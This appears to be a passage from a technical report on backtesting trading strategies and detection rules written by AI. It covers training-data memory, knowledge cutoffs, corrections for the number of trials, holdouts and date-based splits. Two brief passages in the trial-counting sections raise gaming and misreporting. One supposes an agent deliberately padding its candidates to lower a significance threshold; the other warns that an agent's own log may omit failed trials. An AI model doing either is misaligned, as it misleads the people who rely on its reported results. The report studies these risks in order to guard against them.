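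A model may also react to a date for harmless reasons. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) notes that a model might use different parts of its legitimate knowledge for different dates, or be biased towards certain numbers. Li, Zeng and colleagues changed the market data instead, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones, and found that 69–82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This suggests that the agents relied on memory, although an agent that recommends buying regardless of the data would produce the same result.

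### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, so the obvious precaution is to test only on later data, but studies disagree about whether models' knowledge ends at that date. Jia measured the cutoffs of seven models with an official date and found that five were three to eight months earlier than that date, one matched it and one was a month later. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found one model whose useful knowledge ended more than two years before its stated cutoff. *FinCutBench*, in contrast, found two models whose knowledge included facts from after their stated cutoffs.

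| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | Jia |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | Jia |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | *FinCutBench* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | *FinCutBench* |
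| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | *FinCutBench* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | *FinCutBench* |

The two results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Jia looked for the last month in which a model still recalled the market's direction more than 10% of the time. *FinCutBench* gives the first month in which accuracy has finished falling, which is later by design. Its June result for GPT-6 Astra therefore implies that the model has some knowledge of May, only a month past the stated date. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for the difference in definitions to explain. The stated dates also vary in meaning. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge but July 2025 as the end of its training data.

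Starting a backtest at a model's stated cutoff date wastes some usable data if the model's training data ends earlier. If the training data ends later, the test includes outcomes covered by that data, which is a more serious error. The safest start date for the test is therefore the latest of the stated and measured cutoff dates, plus a margin.

To find when a model's knowledge ends, a team can write multiple-choice questions about facts from each month that nobody could have predicted, such as an interest-rate decision that surprised the market. The team then tests the model without web access and looks for the month in which its accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Qian and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, which would have worked for 47% of their numerical facts. The questions should also match the rule's subject, because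 a model's knowledge can end at different times for different subjects. Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge of market movements ended around March 2026, but its knowledge of economic and policy news lasted until about August. Running Jia's full set of tests on a mid-priced model cost $19 to $30.

A multiple-choice test can fail to detect that a model knows about a few major events. *FinCutBench* uses 200 four-option questions a month, so guessing scores 25% on average, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A model that knew 5% of the facts and guessed the rest would score about 29%, which is within that margin. The few facts it knew might include a market crash or a war, the kinds of events that matter most to a trading strategy.

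Asking the model what it knows is much less reliable. In Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. When it said it didn't know, it still chose the right answer 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Telling it to answer as if it were an earlier date cut the share of facts it claimed to know from 39% to 1%, but lowered its accuracy only from 76% to 75%. A prompt that says "assume today is 31 May 2023" therefore mostly changes what the model says it knows.

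### Remedies and their costs

Testing on data from after the cutoff removes the memory problem, but it leaves little data. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly

1 / √T

where T is the length of the test in years. After six months, the standard error is about 1.4, so a measured ratio of 1 has a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 3.8. It takes almost four years to distinguish a true ratio of 1 from zero. By then, the team will probably have switched to a newer model with a later cutoff.

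Hiding names and dates allows a longer test. Wang's benchmark replaces company names with codes, converts dates to day numbers and rescales every price series to start at 100. It runs each period with and without the real names, and the difference shows how much the identities change the model's behaviour. The model may still work out what was hidden. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models reconstructed company names and dates from small clues. Hiding names and dates can also remove information that a live rule would legitimately have. In an older test, however, GPT-3.5 earned better returns from headlines without company names, apparently because its general associations with the companies had interfered with how it interpreted the headlines.

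Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a given date. Ren and colleagues report that strategies based on one of these, ChronoGPT-Instruct, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. If the models were otherwise equally capable, memory of later events would account for 38–46% of the unrestricted models' Sharpe ratios. But the restricted model may also be weaker, in which case memory accounts for less. Qian and colleagues found that three families of such models, all with at most 1.5 billion parameters, scored close to guessing even on facts from before their cutoffs. Benhenda's commercial models are much larger, but their users have to trust the developer about what was in the training data.

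Another method suppresses the memory while the model runs. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, run the model twice for every word it writes. One run sees the market data, and the other sees only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring up memories of what happened next. Each run gives every possible next word a score, and the method combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

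Suppose the data run scores "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 2, while the memory run scores them at 4 and 1. With α at 0.5, both adjusted scores are 2.5, and the preference for buying disappears. The method sets α separately for each stock and date, using a larger value where the model's confidence about what happened seems unusually high.

In tests on five small models, the largest average reduction in past returns was 67%, while the three larger models' returns after the cutoff changed little. The method roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the model's internal scores, which companies that host models may not provide in full. It also can't show how large the correction should have been, so some memory may remain.

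*Profit Mirage* proposes that the model write a strategy as code instead of deciding each trade. AI authors in most of this field already work this way. The code can use only the data it receives, so the model can't recall a price on the day of each trade, but it can still choose a rule because it remembers which stocks did well.

A forward test avoids the problem altogether because the team freezes the rule and scores it on events that happen afterward, but the team has to wait for those events. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), who built a system of 44 investment agents, say in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* that such systems "cannot be completely backtested" because the models were trained on text about market history. A reasonable compromise is to use the older record to reject bad rules and only data from after the model's training cutoff to estimate how well the remaining rules will do.

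### Detection rules and published incidents

All the studies of memory described above concern finance, but we can infer from them that the same problem should affect security rules. Suppose attackers broke into a company in 2024, and a security firm published a report with the attackers' commands, file names and a recommended detection rule. In 2026, the company asks an AI model to write a rule from a sample of the logs and backtests it on the full record of the incident. The rule catches the attack, but the model may have been trained on the report and reproduced its recommended rule.

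Unlike a memory of share prices, this knowledge is useful in live work, because attackers reuse their methods. The company may be right to adopt the rule, but the backtest can't show how well the same author would handle an attack that nobody has written about yet. Memory would mainly inflate recall, while the false-alarm count is probably still sound, since the author has never seen the company's private logs.

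This concern also applies to some experiments in the section on detection rules. The attacks in CTI-REALM came from public reports, some of which the tested models may have read. Sublime Security removed expert rules from ADÉ's knowledge base, but the underlying model may still have learned about those rules or attacks in training.

A team could limit the test to incidents that became public after the author's cutoff, but there may be very few. As calculated earlier, a rule that catches all of five attacks could still miss 45% of similar attacks. The team could also adapt Jia's method by changing file names, web addresses and other incidental details in the sample before the author sees it. If the finished rule contains an original file name that appears nowhere in the altered sample, the author almost certainly remembered it. If the rule catches the altered attack and contains none of the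 original details, there is less reason to suspect that the author relied on memory, although it may still have recognised the attack's general method.

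## Correcting for the number of rules tried

A rule can pass a backtest on clean data because it was the luckiest of many candidates. The winning rule's score reflects both quality and luck, and only the quality carries over to new cases. The expected amount of luck depends on the trial count, the number of candidate rules scored before choosing one.

### How luck produces a winner

Suppose a record contains 20 independent attacks, and a rule truly catches half of all such attacks. It would catch 17 or more of the 20 about once in 776 tests, so a team that tested only this rule could treat 17 catches as strong evidence that it does better than half. Now suppose an AI author writes 1,000 independent rules that are all equally mediocre. The chance that at least one of them catches 17 or more is

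1 − (1 − 1/776)^1000 ≈ 72%

The team would adopt a rule that showed 85% recall in the backtest, but the rule would catch half of the attacks in live use. To keep the chance of a rule passing by luck like this below 5%, the team would have to require a rule to catch at least 19 of the 20 attacks in the backtest.

The same thing happens with trading strategies. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the highest Sharpe ratio to expect from N independent strategies that have no skill at all, tested on y years of data:

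(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. 1/√y is the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio, and the bracket estimates how many standard errors above zero the luckiest strategy's Sharpe ratio will be, which is about 2.5 for 100 strategies.

| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio with five years of data | Years of data needed to keep it down to 1 |
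|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

The first few tries inflate the best result the most. Ten tries already produce an expected best Sharpe ratio of 0.70, and going from 100 tries to 10,000 raises the expected best by only about half. Bailey and colleagues calculate that a researcher with five years of data can try no more than 45 independent strategies before being almost certain to find a worthless one with a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1.

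### Uncounted trials

An AI author can score hundreds of candidates before anyone sees a result. *AgonAlpha* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for trading formulas on WorldQuant BRAIN, an online platform that scores them. At each step, a language model writes 16 formulas, has the platform simulate them all, drops the weaker half each round and submits one. Five users made 60 submissions this way, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 3.48. If each submission came from one such step, the platform had scored at least 960 formulas. The system also reverses a finalist that scores badly, turning its purchases into sales, which gives it a second chance to score well. Ye and colleagues published their full records, so readers can count the trials. Someone who saw only the 60 submissions would undercount them by a factor of 16 or more. Sublime Security's ADÉ also scores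 several versions of a rule before it shows the customer one.

The count should include trials from outside a single run, such as those a team adds by restarting the agent with a new prompt, or those a colleague ran last year when testing similar ideas on the same record. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged every trial of any kind and had reached 545 when it evaluated its planned strategies over just 139 days. With that many trials and so few days, the best of a set of worthless strategies would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, far above anything the study's own strategies achieved.

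Failed trials can also disappear from the files. Yufeng He (2026), in *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining*, examined the records of a project in which AI agents searched for formulas that predict share prices. None of the 1,837 formulas in the project's catalogue, described as its validation on later data, had lost money in the later period, because the software deleted every formula that did. An intermediate file of 2,016 formulas still contained 368 (18%) that had lost money. The project's comparison of two agent designs had a similar fault. One design's average Sharpe ratio, 2.23, covered all the candidates it kept, while the other's, 2.43, covered only the best candidate of each round.

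Yufeng He then rescored a separate list of 1,047 formulas on 40 Chinese stocks, this time keeping every result. Of these, 124 had too little data or weren't supported by the software. Of the other 923 formulas, 252 (27%) pointed in the wrong direction on average. The median rank correlation with returns over the next five days was 0.015, compared with 0.023 for plain trading volume, which needs no AI to discover. The two figures don't cover exactly the same days and stocks, but they give little reason to credit the agents with skill.

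### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for choosing the best of many trials and for returns that don't follow a normal curve. The researcher first collects the Sharpe ratios of all N trials and calculates their variance, V. These give a threshold, which is the best score to expect from luck alone:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

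The bracket is the same as before, but the spread of the actual trials replaces the theoretical standard error. The last step compares the winner with the threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, usually per day, and SR₀ must be in the same units. T is the number of returns. The skewness g₃ is negative for a strategy that makes many small gains and a few large losses, and the kurtosis g₄ is high when extreme days are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make a good Sharpe ratio less convincing. Φ turns the result into a probability, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

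Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the Deflated Sharpe Ratio to the best of 102 strategies that an AI agent had scored on five years of data. That strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69, and the threshold was 1.21. The value inside Φ is roughly (1.69 − 1.21) × √5, or 1.07, which gives a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.86. The strategy failed, and would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 to pass. If it had been the only strategy tried, the threshold would have been zero and its Deflated Sharpe Ratio would have been above 0.999.

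The result depends heavily on how many of the trials were really different. The agent's strategies used only 22 distinct combinations of inputs. If 22 were the right count and the spread stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 0.93 and the strategy would just pass, at 0.96. A follow-up paper, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), found that 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns. Counting every trial is usually the stricter choice, and a team that prefers a smaller count should decide how to calculate it before the search begins.

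The method also assumes each backtest is accurate, so it can't detect leakage, unrealistic trading costs or mistakes in the backtesting software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction of this kind and still get a materially different Sharpe ratio when run in another backtesting program.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

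Another method tests whether the strategy that did best on one part of the historical data also does well on the rest. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) start with a table of returns, with one column for each strategy tried and one row for each day. They divide the rows into 16 equal blocks of time and take every possible choice of eight, which gives 12,870 splits. In each split, they find the strategy with the best score on the chosen eight blocks and rank it against the others on the remaining eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks in the bottom half.

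In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random prices and tried 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on fixed days of the month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. By a standard test for a single strategy, the chance that its true ratio was below zero was under 1%, but the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version's Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, while the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The probability of overfitting clearly distinguished the two cases, but the real pattern would still have failed the customary 5% limit that Bailey and colleagues mention.

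Because the method uses only ranks, a strategy that makes almost nothing can still have a low probability of overfitting if its competitors are worse. The best strategy from Gençay's agent, for example, had a probability of just 1% because most of the other candidates lost money in both halves of each split. Conversely, if all the candidates are good and nearly equal, the probability is high because the winner changes from split to split, even though any of them would be worth using.

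The method needs every serious candidate. Leaving out failures makes the result look better, and so does adding strategies that never had a chance of doing well. Bailey and colleagues advise that when searches improve strategies step by step, the table should contain only the final version from each search. An AI author that revises in a loop works this way, so a team may need to run many separate searches to fill the table. For the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, however, the team should count every version that got a score.

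### Gençay's experiments

In Gençay's August 2026 study, the agent built each strategy from a fixed menu of inputs and operations, none of which used later data, and couldn't write code. One program scored and recorded every candidate. The agent saw results only for a design period. Gençay certified a strategy if the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio in a later, withheld evaluation period excluded zero. All tests included trading costs.

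The main test used 453 large US companies, with 2017–2021 for design and 2022–2025 for evaluation. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, produced the strategy with a ratio of 1.69, which bought stocks that had recently fallen and took trading volume into account. In the evaluation period, its ratio was 0.18, with an interval from −0.80 to 1.14. It gained 4.7% over those four years, while holding all the stocks in equal amounts gained 40.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 got the same instructions, and its best strategy's ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

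Five shorter searches came out differently. All five settled on the same kind of strategy and made money in the evaluation period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the Deflated Sharpe Ratio test. These strategies may still be good. Holding the stocks over the same four years had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, with a standard error of 1/√4, or 0.5. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about −0.4 to 1.6, so four years of data couldn't show that even a plain index-like portfolio has a Sharpe ratio above zero.

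Gençay therefore ran another test with 39 funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, and a nine-year evaluation period (2017–2025). This time the passive benchmarks passed.

| | Design period, 2007–2016 | Evaluation period, 2017–2025 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the S&P 500 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.53 |
| Holding all 39 funds | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.46 |
| Trend-following | 0.42 | 0.49 | −0.13 to 1.24 |
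| Random weights | −0.57 | 0.55 | −0.06 to 1.18 |
| Best AI strategy | 0.37 | −0.23 | −0.82 to 0.33 |

The probability of overfitting for this search, calculated from the design period alone, was 80%, which correctly indicated before the evaluation that the AI strategy was likely overfit. The random portfolio gained 23% over the nine years, so a profit on later data is weak evidence by itself that a strategy works.

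Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the evaluation period, and it passed every statistical test, with a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 1.00. The evaluation period didn't expose the leak because the strategy used the next day's returns there too. Correcting for luck therefore doesn't replace the leakage checks in the previous section.

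Proving a moderate edge takes many years of data. The usual test statistic is the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years, and it has to reach about 2. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs (2/0.6)², or about 11 years, of data from outside the search. Trend-following, which has decades of research behind it, gained 55% in the nine years, but its test statistic reached only 1.5. In these experiments, "not certified" often means that there was too little data to tell whether a strategy works.

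One person wrote both studies and also built the system. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 are no longer the strongest models, and in the August study the agent could use only prices and volumes, without news or company accounts. The strategies traded slowly on daily data, so the results don't apply to firms that make thousands of trades a day and can collect enough evidence within months. Shares and gold also rose a lot during the evaluation years, which hurt any strategy that spent time out of the market. However, the list of companies was current, so it mostly left out firms that had failed, which should have helped the AI strategies.

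Backtests of strategies written by people have also predicted later performance poorly. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where the public could write and backtest trading code. According to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, the backtests covered 2010–2015 and the later data ran from June 2015 to February 2016. Each backtest measure explained only 1–2% of the variation in later performance, and strategies with higher yearly returns in the backtest tended to do worse afterwards. Over only eight months, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.2, so even backtests without overfitting would have predicted these results poorly. Overfitting in the backtests and luck in the later period probably both contributed to the poor predictions.

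### Correcting during the search

Researchers usually apply these corrections after a search has finished. Gençay's follow-up applied the threshold SR₀ during the search, so the agent could accept a strategy only if it beat the best score that luck would explain so far. Of 53 searches of 100 candidates each, 37 used this threshold, and in 36 of those the agent reported no certifiable discovery. In all 16 searches without the threshold, it reported a strategy. The intervals for the chosen strategies on later data included zero in every group, so the threshold changed the agent's reports but didn't lead it to better strategies. A version that stopped once the threshold stayed above the best score reached the same outcome after 8 or 9 trials instead of 100.

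Adding mediocre candidates with similar scores lowers a moving threshold, because they reduce the variance V faster than they raise the term for the number of trials. Suppose 50 trials have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a threshold of about 1.14. If the agent adds 50 candidates that all score exactly the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the threshold to 0.89. A strategy with a ratio of 1 that failed before would now pass, although nobody has learned anything new about it. An agent could do this on purpose, but ordinary small adjustments to one idea have the same effect. Gençay proposes setting a minimum for V before the search and never letting the threshold fall.

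### Counting trials for detection rules and policies

Gençay suggests that the same approach would work outside finance but has not tested it there. For a detection rule, the basic tool is a log of every scored candidate, including those the AI author discarded. Each entry should hold the full text of the rule, the version of the record, the score and the date. The software that runs the replay should write the log, since an agent's own account of its work may leave out failures. *Hard to Fool* (Henry Zhang, 2026) describes a trading system in which each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that nobody can delete or change an entry unnoticed. The system also rejects near-copies of earlier ideas before they use up a trial.

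With the count in hand, the team can adjust the formula for the highest plausible miss rate. For a rule that caught all n attacks and was the best of k candidates, it becomes

m = 1 − (0.05/k)^(1/n)

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of rules tried. It is still valid when the rules are similar, but it is then stricter than necessary.

| Rules tried | Highest plausible miss rate after catching all 20 attacks |
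|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

To show a miss rate below 5%, the best of 1,000 rules would have to catch 194 attacks without a miss, compared with about 60 for a single rule.

Each new wording of a content policy also counts as a trial. Suppose an AI drafts 50 wordings that are all truly 80% accurate, and the team scores them on 1,000 labelled posts. If their errors were independent, the best-scoring wording would appear almost 3 points more accurate than it is. Real rewordings agree on most posts, so the effect is smaller, but it may still exceed the improvement the team hoped to measure.

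### Sealed holdouts

A team can avoid most of this arithmetic by sealing part of the record and scoring only the chosen rule on it. If the sealed cases played no part in the search, the number of rules tried no longer matters. Henry Zhang's system allows one test on this holdout. Before reading any of the data, it permanently records that the holdout has been opened, so even a run that crashes uses up the attempt. In one campaign, a language model proposed a rule for selling options that expire the same day. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in the first period and 3.34 in the second. On the holdout the ratio fell to 0.26, and the system rejected the rule. The holdout covered only six months, so the margin of error is wide, but a strategy with a true ratio near 3 would do that badly only about 3% of the time. Two findings survived across some two dozen campaigns.

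Bailey and colleagues are sceptical of holdouts. They argue that in finance the data are usually public, an experienced researcher already knows how the market behaved, and splitting a small record leaves too little data on both sides. They also object that a holdout doesn't account for the number of trials. This last objection applies when people reuse the holdout. A team that scores 20 rules on the same holdout and adopts the best has run 20 trials on it. A fixed set of labelled posts, such as Pinterest's golden set, stops working as a holdout if the AI writing the rule sees the rule's score on that set after every edit.

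Company logs are private, so a security team can withhold part of them from an AI agent more reliably than a trader can withhold share prices. The agent's account should have no permission to read the withheld part, because an instruction not to look is easy to break by accident. The team should split the logs by date and keep all the emails from one campaign on the same side of the split.

Sealing some of the attacks leaves fewer to test a rule on, and the team can compare that loss with the effect of correcting for trials. With 20 attacks, it might give the author ten and seal the other ten. A rule that catches all ten sealed attacks has a highest plausible miss rate of 26%. If the author instead used all 20 attacks and tried 1,000 rules, a rule that caught all 20 would have a corrected limit of 39%. The two methods give the same limit at 20 rules, and sealing half of the attacks gives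 the tighter one only when the author tries more than that.

### Asking the holdout more than once

A holdout that can be used only once is inconvenient for a team whose AI revises rules every week. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a holdout that can be used repeatedly. The AI works freely with the training data but can access the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. When the AI requests a rule's score, the program compares the rule's scores on the two sets. If they differ by no more than a set threshold, it returns the training score, which the AI already has. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

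Suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points. If a rule has 90% recall in training and 88% on the holdout, the gap is within the threshold, so the author sees 90%. If a rule has 90% recall in training and 70% on the holdout, the author sees a figure near 70% and learns that the rule has overfitted. Because most answers reveal nothing new about the holdout, the author can't gradually fit rules to it.

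A larger holdout gives stronger protection. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on how much any single case can affect the answers. The limit depends on 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ the amount of noise and n the number of cases, and a smaller value means stronger protection. With a budget of 10 and noise of 0.05, the value is 0.004 for a holdout of 100,000 harmless emails, which is excellent protection, and 20 for a holdout of 20 attacks, which is practically none. The method therefore suits measuring false-alarm rates, and a team's few confirmed attacks are better kept for a single final test.

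### Adopting many rules at once

Security teams often need hundreds of rules and can tolerate a few bad ones. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of accepting even one bad rule, which is stricter than they need. False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of bad rules among those the team accepts.

The team first sets a minimum standard, such as a precision of 80%. For each rule it calculates a p-value, the chance that a rule exactly at the minimum would have scored at least as well. A rule with 20 correct flags out of 20 has a p-value of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. The team then sorts the m rules from the lowest p-value to the highest and finds the largest position k at which

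p ≤ (k/m) × q

where q is the share of bad rules it will tolerate. It accepts the first k rules. This is the method that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. With 200 rules and q at 10%, a score of 20 out of 20 is enough as long as at least 24 rules did that well. Under the Bonferroni correction at 5%, each rule would need 38 correct flags out of 38. The method assumes that the rules' results are independent or tend to rise and fall together, and m must include every rule the team scored. A team that discards the 150 worst rules and then sets m to 50 has removed the correction.

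Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* makes the same argument for investors. A test statistic of 2 is significant if only one strategy was tried, but among 100 strategies some will reach it by chance, so the cut-off has to be higher.

### When a rule deserves a lower bar

If someone writes a rule before seeing the data and tests only that rule, the trial count is one. The threshold in the Deflated Sharpe Ratio drops to zero, and the highest plausible miss rate after 20 catches is 14% instead of 39%. This less strict standard applies when an analyst writes a rule from a threat report before ever opening the logs, but not when an AI arrives at the same text after 1,000 scored drafts.

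A team that claims to have tried only one rule needs proof. It should store the complete rule, including its numerical limits and pass marks, with a date that nobody can change afterwards. Henry Zhang's system also locks the code that will calculate the verdict, in some cases before the data exist. If the analyst adjusts a limit after seeing the results, the count of rules tried becomes two. If 50 analysts each register a rule and the company adopts the best, the count is 50.

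The AI writing the rule must also not know the outcomes, so the lower bar is safe only for private logs the model has never seen or for events after its training cutoff.

Even a rule that qualifies can fail. Gençay tested two of the author's own ideas this way. The first, a signal specified before any results were available, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.34 in the design period and −0.15 in the evaluation period. The second, a complete set of trading rules for gold that Gençay already used, gained 34% in 2007–2016 and lost 13% in 2017–2025, while gold rose 257%.

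## Testing for attacks and conditions missing from the record

A sealed holdout protects a team from adopting a rule that did well by luck, but it usually contains the same attacks and market conditions as the rest of the record. A rule can pass on it and still miss an attack nobody has seen before. Teams can't replay future attacks, so they test instead on attacks from a later period, attacks hidden from the AI author, altered copies of old attacks, and attacks they stage themselves.

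### Three kinds of new attack

How useful these substitutes are depends on what is new about the attack. The earlier rule for detecting PowerShell commands that remove Windows Defender is an example.

A variant is a known attack with different details. For example, an attacker might encode the removal command so that its text no longer appears in the log. A team can create such variants and replay them in a backtest to estimate how many the rule catches, at least for the changes the team thinks of.

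A rule may catch a new kind of attack if the attack includes a familiar step. For example, an attacker might break in through a previously unknown flaw and then remove Defender with the usual command, which the rule would catch. Testing old rules on later attacks gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (Holm, 2014) did this with Snort, a program that checks network traffic against a list of rules. The study ran 356 severe attacks against an old rule set. Snort detected an average of 17% of the 183 attacks that were newer than the rules.

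Finally, an attack may leave no trace in the logs that the rule reads. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies files never touches Defender. *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives* (2019) notes that some network attacks don't use the content of data packets, so a detector that inspects only that content may miss them. A replay can't estimate how common such attacks will be. If a team stages one and finds no sign of it in the logs that the rule reads, rewriting the rule's conditions won't help. The company needs a rule that reads other logs, which it may have to start collecting.

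### Splitting the record by date

The simplest test is to show the AI only data from before a certain date, then score the rule it writes on later data. The result can differ greatly from that of splitting the data at random.

Suppose a company has a year of email containing 600 malicious messages, 100 from each of six campaigns. Four campaigns ran between January and August, and two between September and December. In a random split, the rule's author sees 400 of the messages, about 67 from each campaign, and writes conditions that fit every campaign. The rule catches 190 of the other 200 messages, a recall of 95%.

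In a split by date, the author sees the 400 messages from the first four campaigns, and the team tests the rule on the last two. One of these reuses a fake login page from the spring, and the rule catches 80 of its 100 messages. The other is new, and the rule catches 10 of its 100. Recall across both campaigns is 90 out of 200, or 45%.

Both tests use 200 messages that the author never saw. The results differ by 50 points because the random split tests the rule only on campaigns the author already knows. The 95% is a good estimate of the share of further messages from those six campaigns that the rule would catch, which is useful if the campaigns are still running. The 45% is a better guide to next year's campaigns, but it is the average of two very different results.

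Malware researchers have measured similar gaps. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two published detectors of malicious Android apps on 129,728 apps from 2014–2016. With random splits, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. Trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. These detectors were trained models, but an AI that writes rules from examples can also fit its rules too closely to the families it has seen.

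Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a sound test:

- Every training case must be older than every test case.
- The harmless and malicious test cases must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may only learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

Ignoring the last condition can hide the problem completely. When malware made up 90% of the apps in both training and testing, the same split by date gave F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96, but a detector that flagged every app as malware would have scored about 0.95.

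Later studies used more recent data. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) tested how well various methods identify the type of malware. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covered 858,859 apps. The table gives its results for a standard decision-tree model that analyzes an app's code without running it.

| Study | Period | Measure | Random or same-period test | Test on later data |
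|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | 2014–2016 | F1 | 0.91 and 0.83 | 0.58 and 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | 2014–2018 | F1 | 0.85 and 0.84 | 0.47 and 0.36 |
| *Better Call Graphs* | Not stated here | Accuracy | 75% | 56% |
| Kamol and colleagues | 2013–2025 | F1 | 0.92 | 0.40 (near years), 0.36 (far years) |

Not all malware changes this quickly. In *AsmRAG* (2026), an older detector's F1 fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. Results can also vary a lot between tests in the same study. The 0.40 in *McNdroid* had a standard deviation of 0.32.

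Results from a single split date can therefore be good or bad by chance, and Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on one in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. They also show that the date assigned to each case matters. An app's creation date is easy to fake, and old malware often reappears years later. If someone wrote a malicious app in 2014 and published it again in 2018, a test of what an app store would have faced in 2018 should include it. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend using publication dates. For a security team, the equivalent is the date on which the attack reached its own systems.

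The record also has to cover enough time for attacks to change. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show change over time, however the researcher splits it. For example, splitting three days of logs by date would reveal almost nothing about next year's attacks.

### Hiding a whole attack family

Splitting the record by date tests the rule only on the later attacks. To get more tests from the same record, a team can hide one attack campaign or family at a time, have the AI write rules from the rest, and score those rules on the hidden attacks.

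Campos (2026) tested network detectors this way in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, keeping each campaign whole and using calendar days where the data didn't identify campaigns. Campos concludes that poor splits often inflate the near-perfect results in published work.

A summary score can obscure the size of the effect. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a detector caught 93% of attack traffic when traffic was split randomly between training and test data, but only 81% when each recording session was kept whole on one side of the split. Its F1 score, averaged over attacks and harmless traffic, was 88% in both tests. When the detector could read timestamps, it caught more than 99% of attacks with either split. It had probably learned when the attacks took place, a clue that keeping sessions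 together doesn't remove.

In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the researchers hid two attack families from their detectors, which then caught none of the 159 connections from those families. Yet the F1 score, weighted by the number of cases in each class, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless. A team should therefore report recall separately for each hidden family.

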